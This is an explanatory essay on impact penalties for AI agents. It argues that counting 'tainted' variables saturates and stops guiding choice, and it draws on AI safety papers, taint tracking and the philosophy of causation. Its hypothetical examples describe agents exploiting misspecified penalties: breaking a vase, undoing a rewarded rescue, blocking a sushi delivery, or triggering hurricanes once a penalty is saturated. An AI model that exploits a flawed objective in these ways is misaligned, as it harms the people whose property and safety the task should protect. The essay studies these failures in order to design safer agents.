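# Taint saturation: when nearly everything counts as affected by an AI agent

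## Footprint penalties and taint tracking

A household robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If its designers reward the robot only for delivering the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes time and the reward doesn't account for the vase. AI safety researchers call such damage a side effect, meaning a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. One way to limit side effects is to mark everything the robot's actions influence and penalize the robot for each marked thing. These marks are called taint, a term from computer security. Taint saturation occurs when they cover nearly everything, whichever action the robot takes. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how far the marks spread.

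Designers who think of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and that it may not be feasible to name every possible disruption beforehand. The robot has no incentive to protect anything left off the list, so it may wreck it for even a tiny gain on the task. The list also has to grow with the power of the system. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of curing a patient's cancer, which an AI could also achieve by killing her. As the system gains new ways to act, a clause against killing needs a further clause against imprisonment, and another against loss of happiness or liberty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative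 reachability*, accept that explicit penalties can suffice for agents in a narrow set of environments, but they expect the approach to require a lot of human input and to scale badly. These problems motivate the wish for a general heuristic against side effects, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also records.

Armstrong and Levinstein write that heuristic into the agent's objective:

U = u − μR

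Here u is the score for the task, such as prompt delivery of the box. R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ is a positive number, the amount of task score needed to offset one unit of impact. The agent chooses the course of action with the highest U. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u, make scores near the bound fairly easy to reach, and leave R unbounded. Otherwise, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of damage. Most later proposals have the same structure, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) show in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and differ mainly in how they measure impact.

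Armstrong and Levinstein's candidates for R measure degrees of influence in several ways, but a simpler candidate is a count. On his page *low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes instructing the agent to minimise the number of variables it causally affects, though only to object that every act affects all of them. A variable here is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as the position of the vase. Let the tainted set T be everything that counts as affected by the agent at a given time. Then R = |T|, the number of things in T, and μR is a footprint-size penalty. The agent still needs a procedure for deciding which things belong to T.

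### Following marks through a program

Taint tracking, a technique from computer security, is such a procedure. In *Dytan*, a general taint-tracking tool (Clause, Li and Orso, 2007), the user chooses which data to mark at the start (the sources), how the mark passes to other data as the program runs (the propagation rule), and where in the program the tracker checks whether a particular piece of data carries the mark (the sinks).

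Taint tracking is commonly used to guard against attackers who overwrite part of a program's memory. The tracker marks all data from the network and anything the program computes from them. Its sinks are jumps, the instructions that send the program to a new place in its code. If a jump's target is marked, someone on the network may be choosing what the program does next, so the tracker stops the program.

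The simplest mark is a single bit. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) gives the usual rule for combining two values as t₁ ∨ t₂, meaning the result is marked if either operand is. Some applications need richer marks, and the tracker in *The Taint Rabbit* (Galea and Kroening, 2020) can attach to each byte a pointer to a record of where the data came from. One bit per variable is enough for counting what is marked.

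The five-line program below controls a room fan. The temperature sensor is the source, and the command to the fan's motor is the sink.

| Line | Statement | What the tracker does | Tainted set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `reading = sensor()` | Marks the value from the source | {reading} |
| 2 | `lamp = 1` | Adds nothing, since 1 is a constant | {reading} |
| 3 | `report = reading * 2` | Passes the mark along an explicit flow | {reading, report} |
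| 4 | `if reading > 30 then fan = 1 else fan = 0` | Passes the mark along an implicit flow | {reading, report, fan} |
| 5 | `motor(fan)` | Checks `fan` and finds the mark | {reading, report, fan} |

In an explicit flow, one value influences another by being copied or used in a computation. Line 3 multiplies the sensor's reading, so `report` inherits the mark. In an implicit flow, a value has influence by determining which instructions run. Neither the 1 nor the 0 in line 4 comes from the sensor, but the reading determines which of them the program stores, so anyone who looks at `fan` learns whether the room is warmer than 30 degrees. A tracker that followed only explicit flows would finish with {reading, report} and allow line 5, even though the sensor's reading determined whether the fan turns.

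Implicit flows take more work to follow. When a program reaches a branch such as line 4, Clause and colleagues' method stores the marks of the condition and adds them to everything the program writes until the two paths rejoin. This misses cases where the path taken writes nothing. Suppose the program sets `fan = 0` earlier, and line 4 reads only `if reading > 30 then fan = 1`. On a cool day the line writes nothing, so no mark reaches `fan`, although its value of 0 still reveals that the day is cool. Clause and colleagues handle this by inserting a dummy assignment, `fan = fan`, on the empty path. Finding where these assignments are needed means looking at paths the program did not take, and Schwartz and colleagues note that a tracker that watches only a single run cannot do this. It needs a separate analysis of the program's code.

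Researchers now apply the same vocabulary to software agents built on language models. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as any tool that may return text under an attacker's control, such as a web search or an inbox. The flow is explicit if pieces of that text reappear in the agent's output, and implicit if the text influences the agent's decision without appearing in the output.

### From memory cells to the contents of a house

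In the fan program, the tracker covers only the program's memory, so it doesn't track the motor turning or the air moving in the room. A footprint-size penalty extends the procedure to the outside world, with the agent's actions as the source and the variables that describe the world in place of memory cells.

A propagation rule suited to this comes from *Airlock* (2026), a system for containing faults that spread among several AI agents. Let X₀ be the set of things where the contamination starts, and let u → v mean that v made use of u. Then

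taint(v) ⟺ v ∈ X₀, or there is some u → v with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

A thing is tainted if it belongs to the starting set, X₀, or if a tainted thing affected it after becoming tainted. For the robot, X₀ contains whatever its wheels and arms move directly. If the vase falls, its new state affects the water that spills from it, and the water affects the rug, so both become tainted. Taint can't spread backwards in time, so a visitor who left before the vase fell is not tainted by it.

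Taint tracking is harder to apply to an agent's effects on the world than to a program. A program's instructions specify which values depend on which, but a house comes with no such list, so the agent has to rely on its own model of what causes what. The purpose of the check also changes. A security analyst inspects a few sinks, such as jumps, so a large amount of marked memory does no harm as long as none of it reaches them. A footprint-size penalty depends instead on the size of the whole tainted set, so every stray mark increases it.

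The count also needs a baseline, a course of events that carries no penalty and with which the agent's effects are compared. This is usually the course of events in which the agent does nothing, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes that choice as typical in the literature on side effects. Amodei and colleagues warn that with a seemingly simpler baseline, the world's starting state, an agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi.

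"Doing nothing" can mean several things. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent that is present but takes a null action at every step, and also a stepwise version in which the agent skips only its latest action. The stepwise version addresses a perverse incentive for the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. If an agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, a comparison with total inaction keeps penalising it for the vase's survival, so it does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Inaction can also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

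*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows how a working contract can define a software agent's side effects against a baseline. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of at least one designated external component, compared with a null action, and the agent cannot undo that change by itself, freely and immediately. The designated components include financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. Designating components makes the definition usable, but it also brings back a list of things that matter, which a footprint-size penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

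Whatever the baseline, a tracker can make two kinds of error. Over-tainting means marking things that the source did not influence in any way that matters for the tracker's purpose. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of b = a ⊕ a, which programs often use to set a value to zero. The result is 0 whatever a was, but a simple rule marks b whenever a is marked. Under-tainting means failing to mark things that the source did influence, as when a tracker misses the implicit flow in line 4 of the fan program. In attack detection, over-tainting causes false alarms and under-tainting lets real attacks through. For the household robot, over-tainting heavily penalizes harmless actions, and under-tainting leaves some harmful ones unpenalized.

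### A count in a world of a thousand variables

Counting affected variables is attractive because nobody has to say what is valuable. Yudkowsky's page *low impact* describes the question of which variables matter as value-laden, complicated and fragile. A list of dangerous variables also fails once the agent can affect something nobody thought to include. An agent that disturbs fewer variables overall needs no such list, and the hope is that "fewer side effects" has a simple core that a manageable amount of training could teach. Amodei and colleagues add a reason to expect that a blunt measure would mostly err on the right side. The present state of a home or office tends to reflect what people want, so an unrequested change is more likely to make things worse than better. They also expect side effects to be similar across tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid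 knocking over furniture.

Suppose 1,000 variables describe the house. The robot scores 1 for delivering the box, minus 0.01 for every second it takes, and 0 if it stays where it is. The short path takes 8 seconds and the detour takes 12, so u is 0.92 for the short path and 0.88 for the detour. Without a penalty, the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase.

Now the designers add a penalty of μ = 0.01 for each marked variable. The detour marks three of the thousand variables: the robot's position, the box's position and the battery's charge. The short path marks those three and six more: the state of the vase, the position of the shards, the flowers, the water on the floor, the damp in the rug and a socket that the water shorts. The detour now scores U = 0.88 − 0.03 = 0.85 and the short path U = 0.92 − 0.09 = 0.83. The robot therefore takes the detour, which protects both the vase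 and the socket, even though nobody told it about vases.

The result holds for any μ between about 0.007 and 0.29. Above the lower limit, 6μ exceeds 0.04 and the detour scores higher than the short path. Below the upper limit, the detour scores higher than standing still. The upper limit matters because a footprint-size penalty should discourage needless effects without stopping the work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent making an omelette needs a penalty weight low enough that it still breaks the eggs. Designers usually fix this weight in advance, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the corresponding weight of a related penalty while the agent runs, to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations.

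A count still depends on one choice by its designers, which is how they divide the world into variables. If they describe every shard of the vase separately, the short path gets a much larger penalty, and if they treat "the room" as one variable, both paths get nearly the same penalty. Amodei and colleagues raise this difficulty for impact measures in general, noting that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the description.

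The example also works because its marks stop spreading. The box stays where the robot left it, the water dries, and at least 991 variables stay clean on either path. In an occupied house, the owner notices the box, opens it an hour earlier than she otherwise would have, and phones a friend about what is inside. Under the propagation rule, each of these steps spreads the mark. Schwartz and colleagues observe something similar in computers, where more and more values become marked as a program runs, often with less and less precision. If the marks on both paths keep spreading, the difference between three marks and nine may not last.

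## Being downstream of an action and being changed by it

In the household example, the owner phones a friend about the box, and the propagation rule marks the friend. The mark stays even if the friend hangs up and spends the evening just as she would have done anyway. Whether it is a mistake depends on what "affected" means. Philosophers have several competing theories of causation, and Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of them gives a complete analysis, although some help to separate concepts that the single word "cause" covers. A mark could stand for any of four relations:

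- **Ancestry:** a path of influence leads from the action to the thing, through any number of steps.
- **Dependence:** the thing would have been different without the action.
- **Production:** a physical process carried something, such as momentum, from the action to the thing.
- **Influence by degree:** the thing varies appreciably as the action varies.

Four small cases show how these relations differ. A program computes y = 0 × x. Suzy throws a rock that shatters a bottle, a moment before Billy's rock would have shattered it. A pool player chalks her cue, which leaves a blue spot on the cue ball, and the cue ball knocks the eight ball into a pocket. Someone sneezes, and atoms a thousand kilometres away shift very slightly.

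| Action and outcome | Ancestry | Dependence | Production | Influence by degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of x, and the value of y | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Suzy's throw, and the broken bottle | Yes | No | Yes | Large |
| The chalk, and where the eight ball ends up | Yes, if one variable describes the whole cue ball | No | Yes | None |
| The sneeze, and the position of a distant atom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minute |

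### Ancestry and the tainted set

Taint tracking follows ancestry. As with a ⊕ a, the tracker marks y simply because the instruction that computes it reads x.

Ancestry is also transitive, so if a path leads from A to B and another from B to C, a path leads from A to C. This can link events that people wouldn't ordinarily connect. Yablo's *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* adapts a case from Laurie Paul in which a philosopher breaks her wrist while skiing. She can still type but can't write by hand, so the next day she types a paper, and a journal later publishes it. The injury led to the typing and the typing led to the publication, but few people would say the injury caused the publication.

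Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, defends a sense of "cause" in which the big bang is probably one of the causes of today's snowfall. Nobody would mention the big bang when asked why it snowed, but Hall does not see this as an objection, because a complete list of causes can include many that are not worth mentioning. A footprint-size penalty would penalize the agent for everything it causes in this sense, even where its contribution is not worth mentioning.

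A mark also doesn't weaken with distance, so something ten steps from the action adds as much to the count as something one step away. Once a path reaches a shared system, such as the air in a building or the price of electricity, everything that draws on it joins the tainted set. How quickly this happens depends on how densely things are connected.

### Dependence and the difference set

Dependence compares two courses of events. The difference set contains every variable whose value differs between them:

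D = {v : v with the action ≠ v under the baseline}

Suppose an agent sets x to 1 instead of its baseline value of 0, and someone else has already set w to 1. A program then computes y = 0 × x and z = max(x, w). The tainted set is {x, y, z}, since both computations read x. The difference set is only {x}, because y is 0 and z is 1 whether x is 0 or 1.

Every variable in the difference set is also in the tainted set if the agent's model lists everything each variable can depend on and chance events turn out the same way in both courses of events. Under these conditions, a variable that no path from the action reaches has the same inputs in both, and therefore the same value. The tainted set can be much larger than the difference set, because there can be a path from the action to a variable even when the action doesn't change that variable's value.

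A tracker that follows only what actually happens can also miss real differences. In an example from Hall, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have destroyed a bomber hundreds of miles away. The bombing depends on his shot, but nothing travels from his plane to the bomber. Hall calls this double prevention, because the pilot prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. The case resembles the branch in the fan program that writes nothing on a cool day. A household robot could do serious harm in the same way by taking the battery out of a smoke alarm. If a fire starts that night, the owner stays asleep because no alarm rings.

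Dependence also misses causes that had a backup. If Suzy hadn't thrown her rock, Billy's would have broken the bottle, so an hour later the bottle is broken either way. Likewise, if a robot knocks over a vase just before the cat would have, the vase won't be in the later difference set. That may be acceptable if the designers care only about the final state of the house, but it's a poor guide to who broke the vase.

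One remedy is to follow dependence step by step. In *How Effects Depend on Their Causes*, Björnsson describes two people waiting for an elevator. You push the button, and I would have pushed it if I hadn't seen you do so, so the elevator's stop doesn't depend on your push. But the stop does depend on the signal in the wire, since by then I have already decided not to push, and the signal depends on your push. David Lewis's earlier theory counted such a chain as causation. This correctly makes your push a cause, but it also makes causation transitive, so a penalty based on it would spread much as ancestry does. It doesn't help with Suzy either, as Hall points out, because Billy's rock could replace hers at every stage of its flight.

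The difference set is also harder to determine. An agent can build a tainted set by tracing what happened, but to build a difference set it has to know what would have happened otherwise. Maudlin (2004) describes a particle that starts to move after a collision, in a world where forces act only at very short range. If only one other particle came close enough, we know what caused the motion. But we may not know what would have happened without the collision, because nearby equipment might have been tracking the particles and ready to intervene. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, similarly says that historians trace chains of causes because claims about what would have happened otherwise become very speculative over long periods.

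### Production by a physical process

Production gives a simple reason to treat Suzy and Billy differently: her rock hit the bottle and his did not. The philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to define the kind of process involved. *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (Hitchcock, 1995) sets out the definition and its difficulties.

On Salmon's 1984 account, a causal process is one that can transmit a mark, meaning a change made at one point by a single local interaction that then persists without further intervention. A baseball in flight is a causal process because a scuff from sandpaper stays on it. A spot of light sweeping across a wall is not, because a filter held in front of one section of the wall dims the spot only while it crosses that section. A taint tracker's marks are entries in its own records rather than physical changes, but like Salmon's marks they show where influence could have travelled.

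The definition leaves out whether a change matters to the outcome. In the pool shot, the player's strike gives the cue ball a blue spot and a new momentum. Both persist as the ball rolls, so either is enough to show that the ball is a causal process. But only the momentum explains why the eight ball went into the pocket, since the eight ball would have gone in without the spot. Hitchcock also imagines someone dressed as a witch who touches some salt with a wand to cast a dissolving spell. The touch is a real physical interaction, but the salt would have dissolved in water anyway.

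Hitchcock concludes that explanatory relevance holds between properties, such as the cue ball's momentum and the eight ball's position, and not between regions of space and time. If a tracker's designers use one variable for everything about the cue ball, the tracker will mark the eight ball as affected by the chalk. If they use separate variables for colour and momentum, the tracker can limit the mark to the cue ball's colour. But separating the variables doesn't settle which properties matter.

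Salmon later replaced marks with physical quantities, drawing on work by Phil Dowe. In the version closest to Dowe's, a causal interaction is a meeting in which objects exchange a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge, whose total stays constant in a closed system. Salmon required a causal process to transmit such a quantity, but Dowe (1995), in *Causality and conserved quantities*, argued that it need only possess one. Hitchcock thinks neither version solves the relevance problem, because the moving cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge, but only its linear momentum matters to where the eight ball ends up.

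Such exchanges are also almost everywhere. *The metaphysics of causal models* objects that a naive process theory "massively overgenerates causes", because light passes even from Billy's throw to the bottle. Hitchcock notes that a speeding bullet exchanges energy with every air molecule it hits. A robot crossing a room does the same, and it also warms the air and reflects light onto the walls. A tracker that marked everything the robot had passed energy or momentum to would soon mark the whole room, whether the robot took the short path or the detour.

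Hall argues that dependence and production are two concepts of causation. In his account, production is transitive and runs through a continuous series of steps in space and time, whereas dependence can hold without any such connection. A penalty based on production would therefore miss the disabled smoke alarm while penalizing the robot for the air it pushed aside.

### Russell, Field and the past light cone

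Dependence seems to count fewer things as affected than ancestry or production does, but an argument from physics threatens it too. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that causation was "a relic of a bygone age" that advanced sciences could do without. Field (2003), in *Causation in a Physical World*, summarises the argument as the claim that fundamental physical theories leave no place for causation as people normally understand it. Like Field, Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, finds two arguments in Russell. The first is that fundamental laws fix the past from the present just as they fix the future, so they don't distinguish causes from effects. The second, which is the one that matters for side effects, is about how much of the world it takes to determine a single event.

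Suppose a cause has to guarantee its effect. In Eagle's example, Slim shoots Bruce and kills him. The shot alone doesn't guarantee the death, because Slim could have missed, or Sharon could have thrown herself in front of the bullet. To guarantee it, we have to add that Sharon didn't do this, that the bullet didn't explode in mid-air, and that nothing else interfered.

Since no influence travels faster than light, anything that could have interfered with an event lies in its past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal could have reached it. One second before Bruce's death, the cross-section of that cone is a ball about 300,000 kilometres in radius, which contains the whole Earth. Physical laws guarantee the death only given the state of everything in that ball. They don't distinguish the gun from a stone on the far side of the planet that merely failed to get in the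 way. In this sense, Eagle writes, physics "counts every past event as a cause".

Eagle adds that the same reasoning generates spurious effects. If an event's causes include everything in its past light cone, then an action's effects include everything in its future light cone. Light could cross the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so everything that happened on the planet after that would count as an effect of the action.

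This argument doesn't show that an outcome depends on every detail needed to guarantee it. To guarantee Bruce's death, we have to rule out the possibility that the distant stone is a missile about to intercept the bullet, but it doesn't follow that he would have lived if the stone had been a metre to the left. To show that an action changes everything in its future light cone, we need an influence that actually reaches everything there.

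Through gravity, even an action as small as a sneeze slightly affects distant objects. Lewis observes that a distant planet very slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so makes a tiny difference to how the bottle shatters. By Newton's law, moving one gram of air by one metre changes the pull on an atom 1,000 kilometres away by about 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Over a day, that would shift an otherwise undisturbed atom by about 5 × 10⁻²² metres, less than a millionth of the width of a proton. A comparison with unlimited precision would include this atom in the difference set and count it the same as a broken vase.

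One reply is that every event in the cross-section is, strictly speaking, a cause, but speakers single out the gunshot as relevant because of their interests and purposes. Eagle accepts a version of this reply, while acknowledging that an event's physical description doesn't include its salience. The designers of a side-effect penalty therefore have to specify what counts as relevant.

Eagle's other reply drops the demand for a guarantee. If A guarantees B, then A together with any further fact also guarantees B, so A has to rule out every possible interference in advance. With claims about what would have happened, a further fact can change the result. It can be true that Bruce would have lived if Slim had not fired, but would have died if Slim had not fired and Sharon had. The gunshot can therefore make the difference to Bruce's death without fixing the state of the whole planet. This reply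 works well for a coarse outcome, such as whether Bruce is alive, but it does much less to limit the difference set if the variables are the exact positions of atoms.

Philosophers still disagree about the status of causation. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025), in *How causal realism survived Russell's attack*, describe how defenders of causation strengthened their theories in response to Russell. Norton (2024), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, is more sceptical and suggests that sorting causes from non-causes may be like a florist's division of plants into flowers and weeds, which is useful to customers but has no deeper basis in botany. The designer of a penalty can leave that dispute open but still needs a division that is useful for the task.

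### Influence by degree

Lewis looked for a division based on the size of the difference. He worried that counting every slight difference would produce "a flood of spurious causes". His simplest answer is that people may ignore negligible differences, just as they call a box empty when it contains a little dust.

A cut-off on size doesn't always give the right answer, because a genuine cause can also make a very small difference. Suppose Suzy throws only just before Billy, with a nearly identical rock. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered almost as it did, and the change might be no greater than that due to some spurious cause. Lewis therefore considers a range of alternatives to the throw, and not only its absence. Let C₁, C₂, … be versions of an event C that are not too far from what actually happened. C influences E if there is a substantial range of these versions such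 that

if C₁ had occurred, E₁ would have occurred; if C₂ had occurred, E₂ would have occurred; and so on,

where at least some of the outcomes E₁, E₂, … differ from each other. If Suzy had aimed at the neck of the bottle or thrown a heavier rock, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Suzy therefore has much more influence on the shattering than Billy, although the bottle would have broken without her.

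In the other cases, changing x leaves y at 0, and changing the colour of the chalk leaves the eight ball in the pocket. A stronger sneeze moves the distant atom, but only by another tiny amount. Lewis says that influence comes in degrees "in a rough and multidimensional way", depending on how many versions of C there are, how far apart they lie and how much the outcomes differ. He doesn't combine these into the single number that a penalty would need.

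Each step in a chain can also influence the next without the first influencing the last. Lewis uses a story by Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he is about to do what she wants and leaves him alone. Had she read anything else, she would have taken control and produced the same behaviour. Jones's initial brain state influences what the neuroscientist finds and decides. Her decision not to intervene and his later brain state together influence how he behaves. Yet no change to his initial brain state would have altered his behaviour, because she would have intervened.

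This is why influence need not saturate as ancestry does, although it can grow along a chain in a system that amplifies small differences. Lewis still wanted Jones's brain state to count as a cause of his behaviour, so he defined causation as a chain of influences, which makes it transitive again. A penalty based on influence in Lewis's sense could therefore stay small where one based on causation in his sense would keep spreading.

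Several philosophers deny that influence captures causation at all. Hall, crediting Yablo, replaces Billy's rock with a "Smart Rock" that monitors Suzy's throw and would correct any deviation, so that the bottle always shatters in exactly the same way and at the same time. Suzy's throw still breaks the bottle, but neither the throw nor any stage of her rock's flight makes a difference to the result. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, finds a counterexample of Hall's more persuasive than one of Jonathan Schaffer's, because Hall's lacks even the step-by-step influence that would satisfy Lewis's theory. This objection has limited force against a penalty that depends only on the state of the world, since the world ends up the same with or without the throw.

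*Causation, influence, and effluence* (Schaffer, 2001) describes a case that is more troubling for designers. Pam presses a button, and Vic is electrocuted. Such a button works equally well whether she presses it gently or firmly, so small changes to the press make no difference to Vic. An agent that considered only such changes would find that the press had no influence on his death. Lewis allows the alternatives to include the event not happening at all, but he doesn't require it. A penalty would have to require it, or an agent could do great harm through switches without being penalized.

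The degrees themselves are also open to dispute. In *Degrees of Causation*, Goh (2020) discusses a case in which Sylvie and Bruno each fire a ball at a jar, and argues that Lewis's theory fails to capture intuitions about how much each shot caused the jar to shatter. An agent with a graded penalty would use such comparisons to choose between actions, so errors in them would affect what it does.

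## Why a penalty that every action maximises stops guiding choice

A count gives a sneeze's minute effect on a distant atom the same weight as a broken vase. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, argues that such a count can't single out dangerous actions. His argument has three premises:

1. Every act influences everything in its future light cone.
2. The penalty counts the things an act influences, regardless of how much it influences them.
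3. Taking the same amount off the score of every option leaves their ranking unchanged.

The first two premises imply that every action gets the same penalty, the highest possible. By the third, the agent then ranks its options exactly as it would without a penalty.

The first premise comes from physics. Two acts that a robot could begin at the same time and place have the same future light cone, so exactly the same things count as affected whichever act it chooses. This is a stronger premise than the claim that every act has many effects.

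The second premise describes a design decision, so designers could avoid the conclusion by measuring something other than a count. The third is arithmetic, but it supports the argument only if "every option" includes doing nothing. Many penalties are zero for inaction, which changes the result.

### A fixed charge for acting

Suppose 1,000 variables describe the agent's surroundings. The agent can take action A, take action B or do nothing. A is the careful way to do the task. It gives a task score of 10 and marks 3 variables, while B gives a score of 12 and marks 60. As before, U is the task score minus μ for each marked variable.

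| | A | B | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Marks before saturation | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| U at μ = 0.05 | 9.85 | 9 | 0 |
| Marks after saturation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| U at μ = 0.05 | −40 | −38 | 0 |
| U at μ = 0.005 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Before saturation, the penalty works as intended. It subtracts 0.15 from A and 3 from B, so the agent picks A, as it would for any μ between about 0.035 and 3.3.

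After saturation, both actions get a penalty of 1,000μ. At μ = 0.05 the penalty is 50, far more than either action's task score, so the agent does nothing. If the designers lower μ to 0.005, the penalty falls to 5 and the agent picks B. The switch happens at μ = 0.012, where the penalty equals B's task score. No value of μ makes the agent pick A, because B's task score is 2 points higher and the penalty is the same for both. The penalty can therefore affect whether the agent acts, but not which action it takes.

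Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in environments that are highly sensitive to what the agent does. Either the agent does nothing, or the weight is so low that the penalty no longer prevents harmful side effects. This undermines the common method of starting with a high weight and reducing it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that designers might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, then step over the safe range into the dangerous one. In the saturated example, smaller steps wouldn't help because there is no safe range, and the first action the designers would see is B.

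Saturation doesn't have to be complete for this to happen. Let u_A and u_B be the task scores, and c_A and c_B the numbers of marks. The agent prefers A to doing nothing if μc_A < u_A, and prefers A to B if μ(c_B − c_A) > u_B − u_A. Some μ satisfies both conditions only if

c_B / c_A > u_B / u_A.

The task scores have a ratio of 1.2. Before saturation, the marks have a ratio of 20, which leaves a wide range of suitable weights. If A marks 800 variables and B marks all 1,000, the ratio is 1.25, and the weight μ must lie between 0.01 and 0.0125. If A marks 900, the ratio is 1.11, which is below the task-score ratio, so no weight works even though A still leaves 100 variables untouched.

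Armstrong and Levinstein's upper bound on the task score makes this condition easier to meet. With a bound of 10, A and B get the same task score, so the agent prefers A if it makes even one fewer mark than B. But when both mark everything, they tie, and the agent has no reason to take the careful action.

A fixed penalty can still be useful for stopping an agent. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post that proposes a different kind of penalty, includes a fixed one as a failsafe. If the unit in which the agent measures impact falls to zero, every action except the null action gets a penalty large enough to make inaction the best choice. The agent can also signal that this has happened so that its operators can take it offline.

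A large penalty is also useful if only some actions trigger it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as discharging weapons. If only the atypical actions disturb everything, the penalty can block them without interfering much with normal work. The dilemma arises when moving around is enough to trigger the full penalty.

### When doing nothing also leaves marks

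Inaction has effects too, although we have assumed so far that it has none. An idle computer still switches transistors, which moves electrons, and Yudkowsky includes such internal events among the influences that reach the whole light cone. *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, extends this to human thoughts. In its example, if its writer had thought of the right name for a garden plant instead of the wrong one, the Sun's atoms would be in different positions eight minutes later.

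If designers count these influences, doing nothing also receives a penalty of 1,000μ. At μ = 0.05, A scores −40, B scores −38 and inaction scores −50. At μ = 0.005, the scores are 5, 7 and −5. The agent picks B at every μ, so it behaves as if it had no penalty, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

If the penalty instead counts the variables in the difference set, the baseline determines the penalty for inaction. The table is based on the assumption that any departure from the baseline eventually changes all 1,000 variables.

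| Baseline | Charge for doing nothing | Charge for acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was never switched on | 1,000μ | 1,000μ | The agent picks B at any μ |
| The AI is on but has never acted | 0 until its first action | 1,000μ for the first action, then nothing extra | The agent does nothing, or acts once and then has no further restraint |
| The AI skips only its latest action | 0 | 1,000μ for every action | The agent does nothing, or favours plans with few actions |

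With the first baseline, the AI's presence alone changes everything. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a world with the AI switched on must differ physically from one with it off, and that the differences compound over time. They therefore look for measures that ignore unimportant differences.

With the second baseline, the first action triggers the full penalty and later actions add nothing to it. Once the household robot has crossed the room, every variable already differs from what it would have been if the robot had stayed still, so knocking over the vase afterwards doesn't increase the count.

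The third baseline can make the robot more destructive. The detour takes 12 seconds and the short path through the vase takes 8. Suppose the robot chooses an action every second and each action receives a penalty of c. The detour then scores 0.88 − 12c and the short path scores 0.92 − 8c. The penalty therefore increases the short path's lead from 0.04 to 0.04 + 4c.

### Distance in a chaotic world

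Designers might instead add up how far things move. A distant atom that shifts by a tiny fraction of a proton's width would then add almost nothing. Yudkowsky considers a penalty based on the expected total shift of all atoms and argues that it fails because of chaos. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow until they are as large as the differences between unrelated states. If the universe contains even one sufficiently chaotic process, even a sneeze eventually produces a very large expected shift.

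Suppose an action makes an initial difference ε to the air, and this difference doubles at every step. After t steps it is ε × 2ᵗ, until it approaches L, the typical distance between two unrelated states of the atmosphere, and levels off. An action that disturbs the air a thousand times less than another reaches L only about ten steps later, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After that, both actions get about the same penalty for their effects on the weather.

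The agent can know that this penalty will be large without forecasting the weather. The LessWrong post describes someone who suspects that switching on an AI will change where a hurricane occurs. They may have no idea where it will occur, but they can still be confident that the worlds with and without the AI switched on will differ greatly. For the same reason, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, rejects comparison with a single inaction state in chaotic environments.

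Human affairs can be just as sensitive. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. They argue that the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

A distance-based penalty can also be too permissive. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that has already changed the weather as much as possible just by acting. Deliberately causing a hurricane, or destroying a target with lightning, would then not increase its penalty, since the air molecules were going to end up in different places anyway. The penalty would not deter some of the most destructive things the agent could do through the weather.

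Unlike a saturated count, a total distance can still reflect effects outside the chaotic system. Suppose A and B have direct effects of 3 and 60 units, and chaos adds L units to each. By the same ratio test as before, a μ that favours A exists only if (60 + L) / (3 + L) > 1.2, so L must be below 282. When L is larger, any weight low enough to permit A is too low for the 57-unit difference to outweigh B's higher task score.

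Yudkowsky leaves open the possibility that some impact measure could work. He can easily imagine aliens who make decisions differently devising a measure that humans would also consider safe, which suggests that noticing big effects may not require knowledge of human values. But he requires that a safe measure not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low impact. Neither the count nor the total distance meets that requirement.

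### Subtracting marks and adding them up over time

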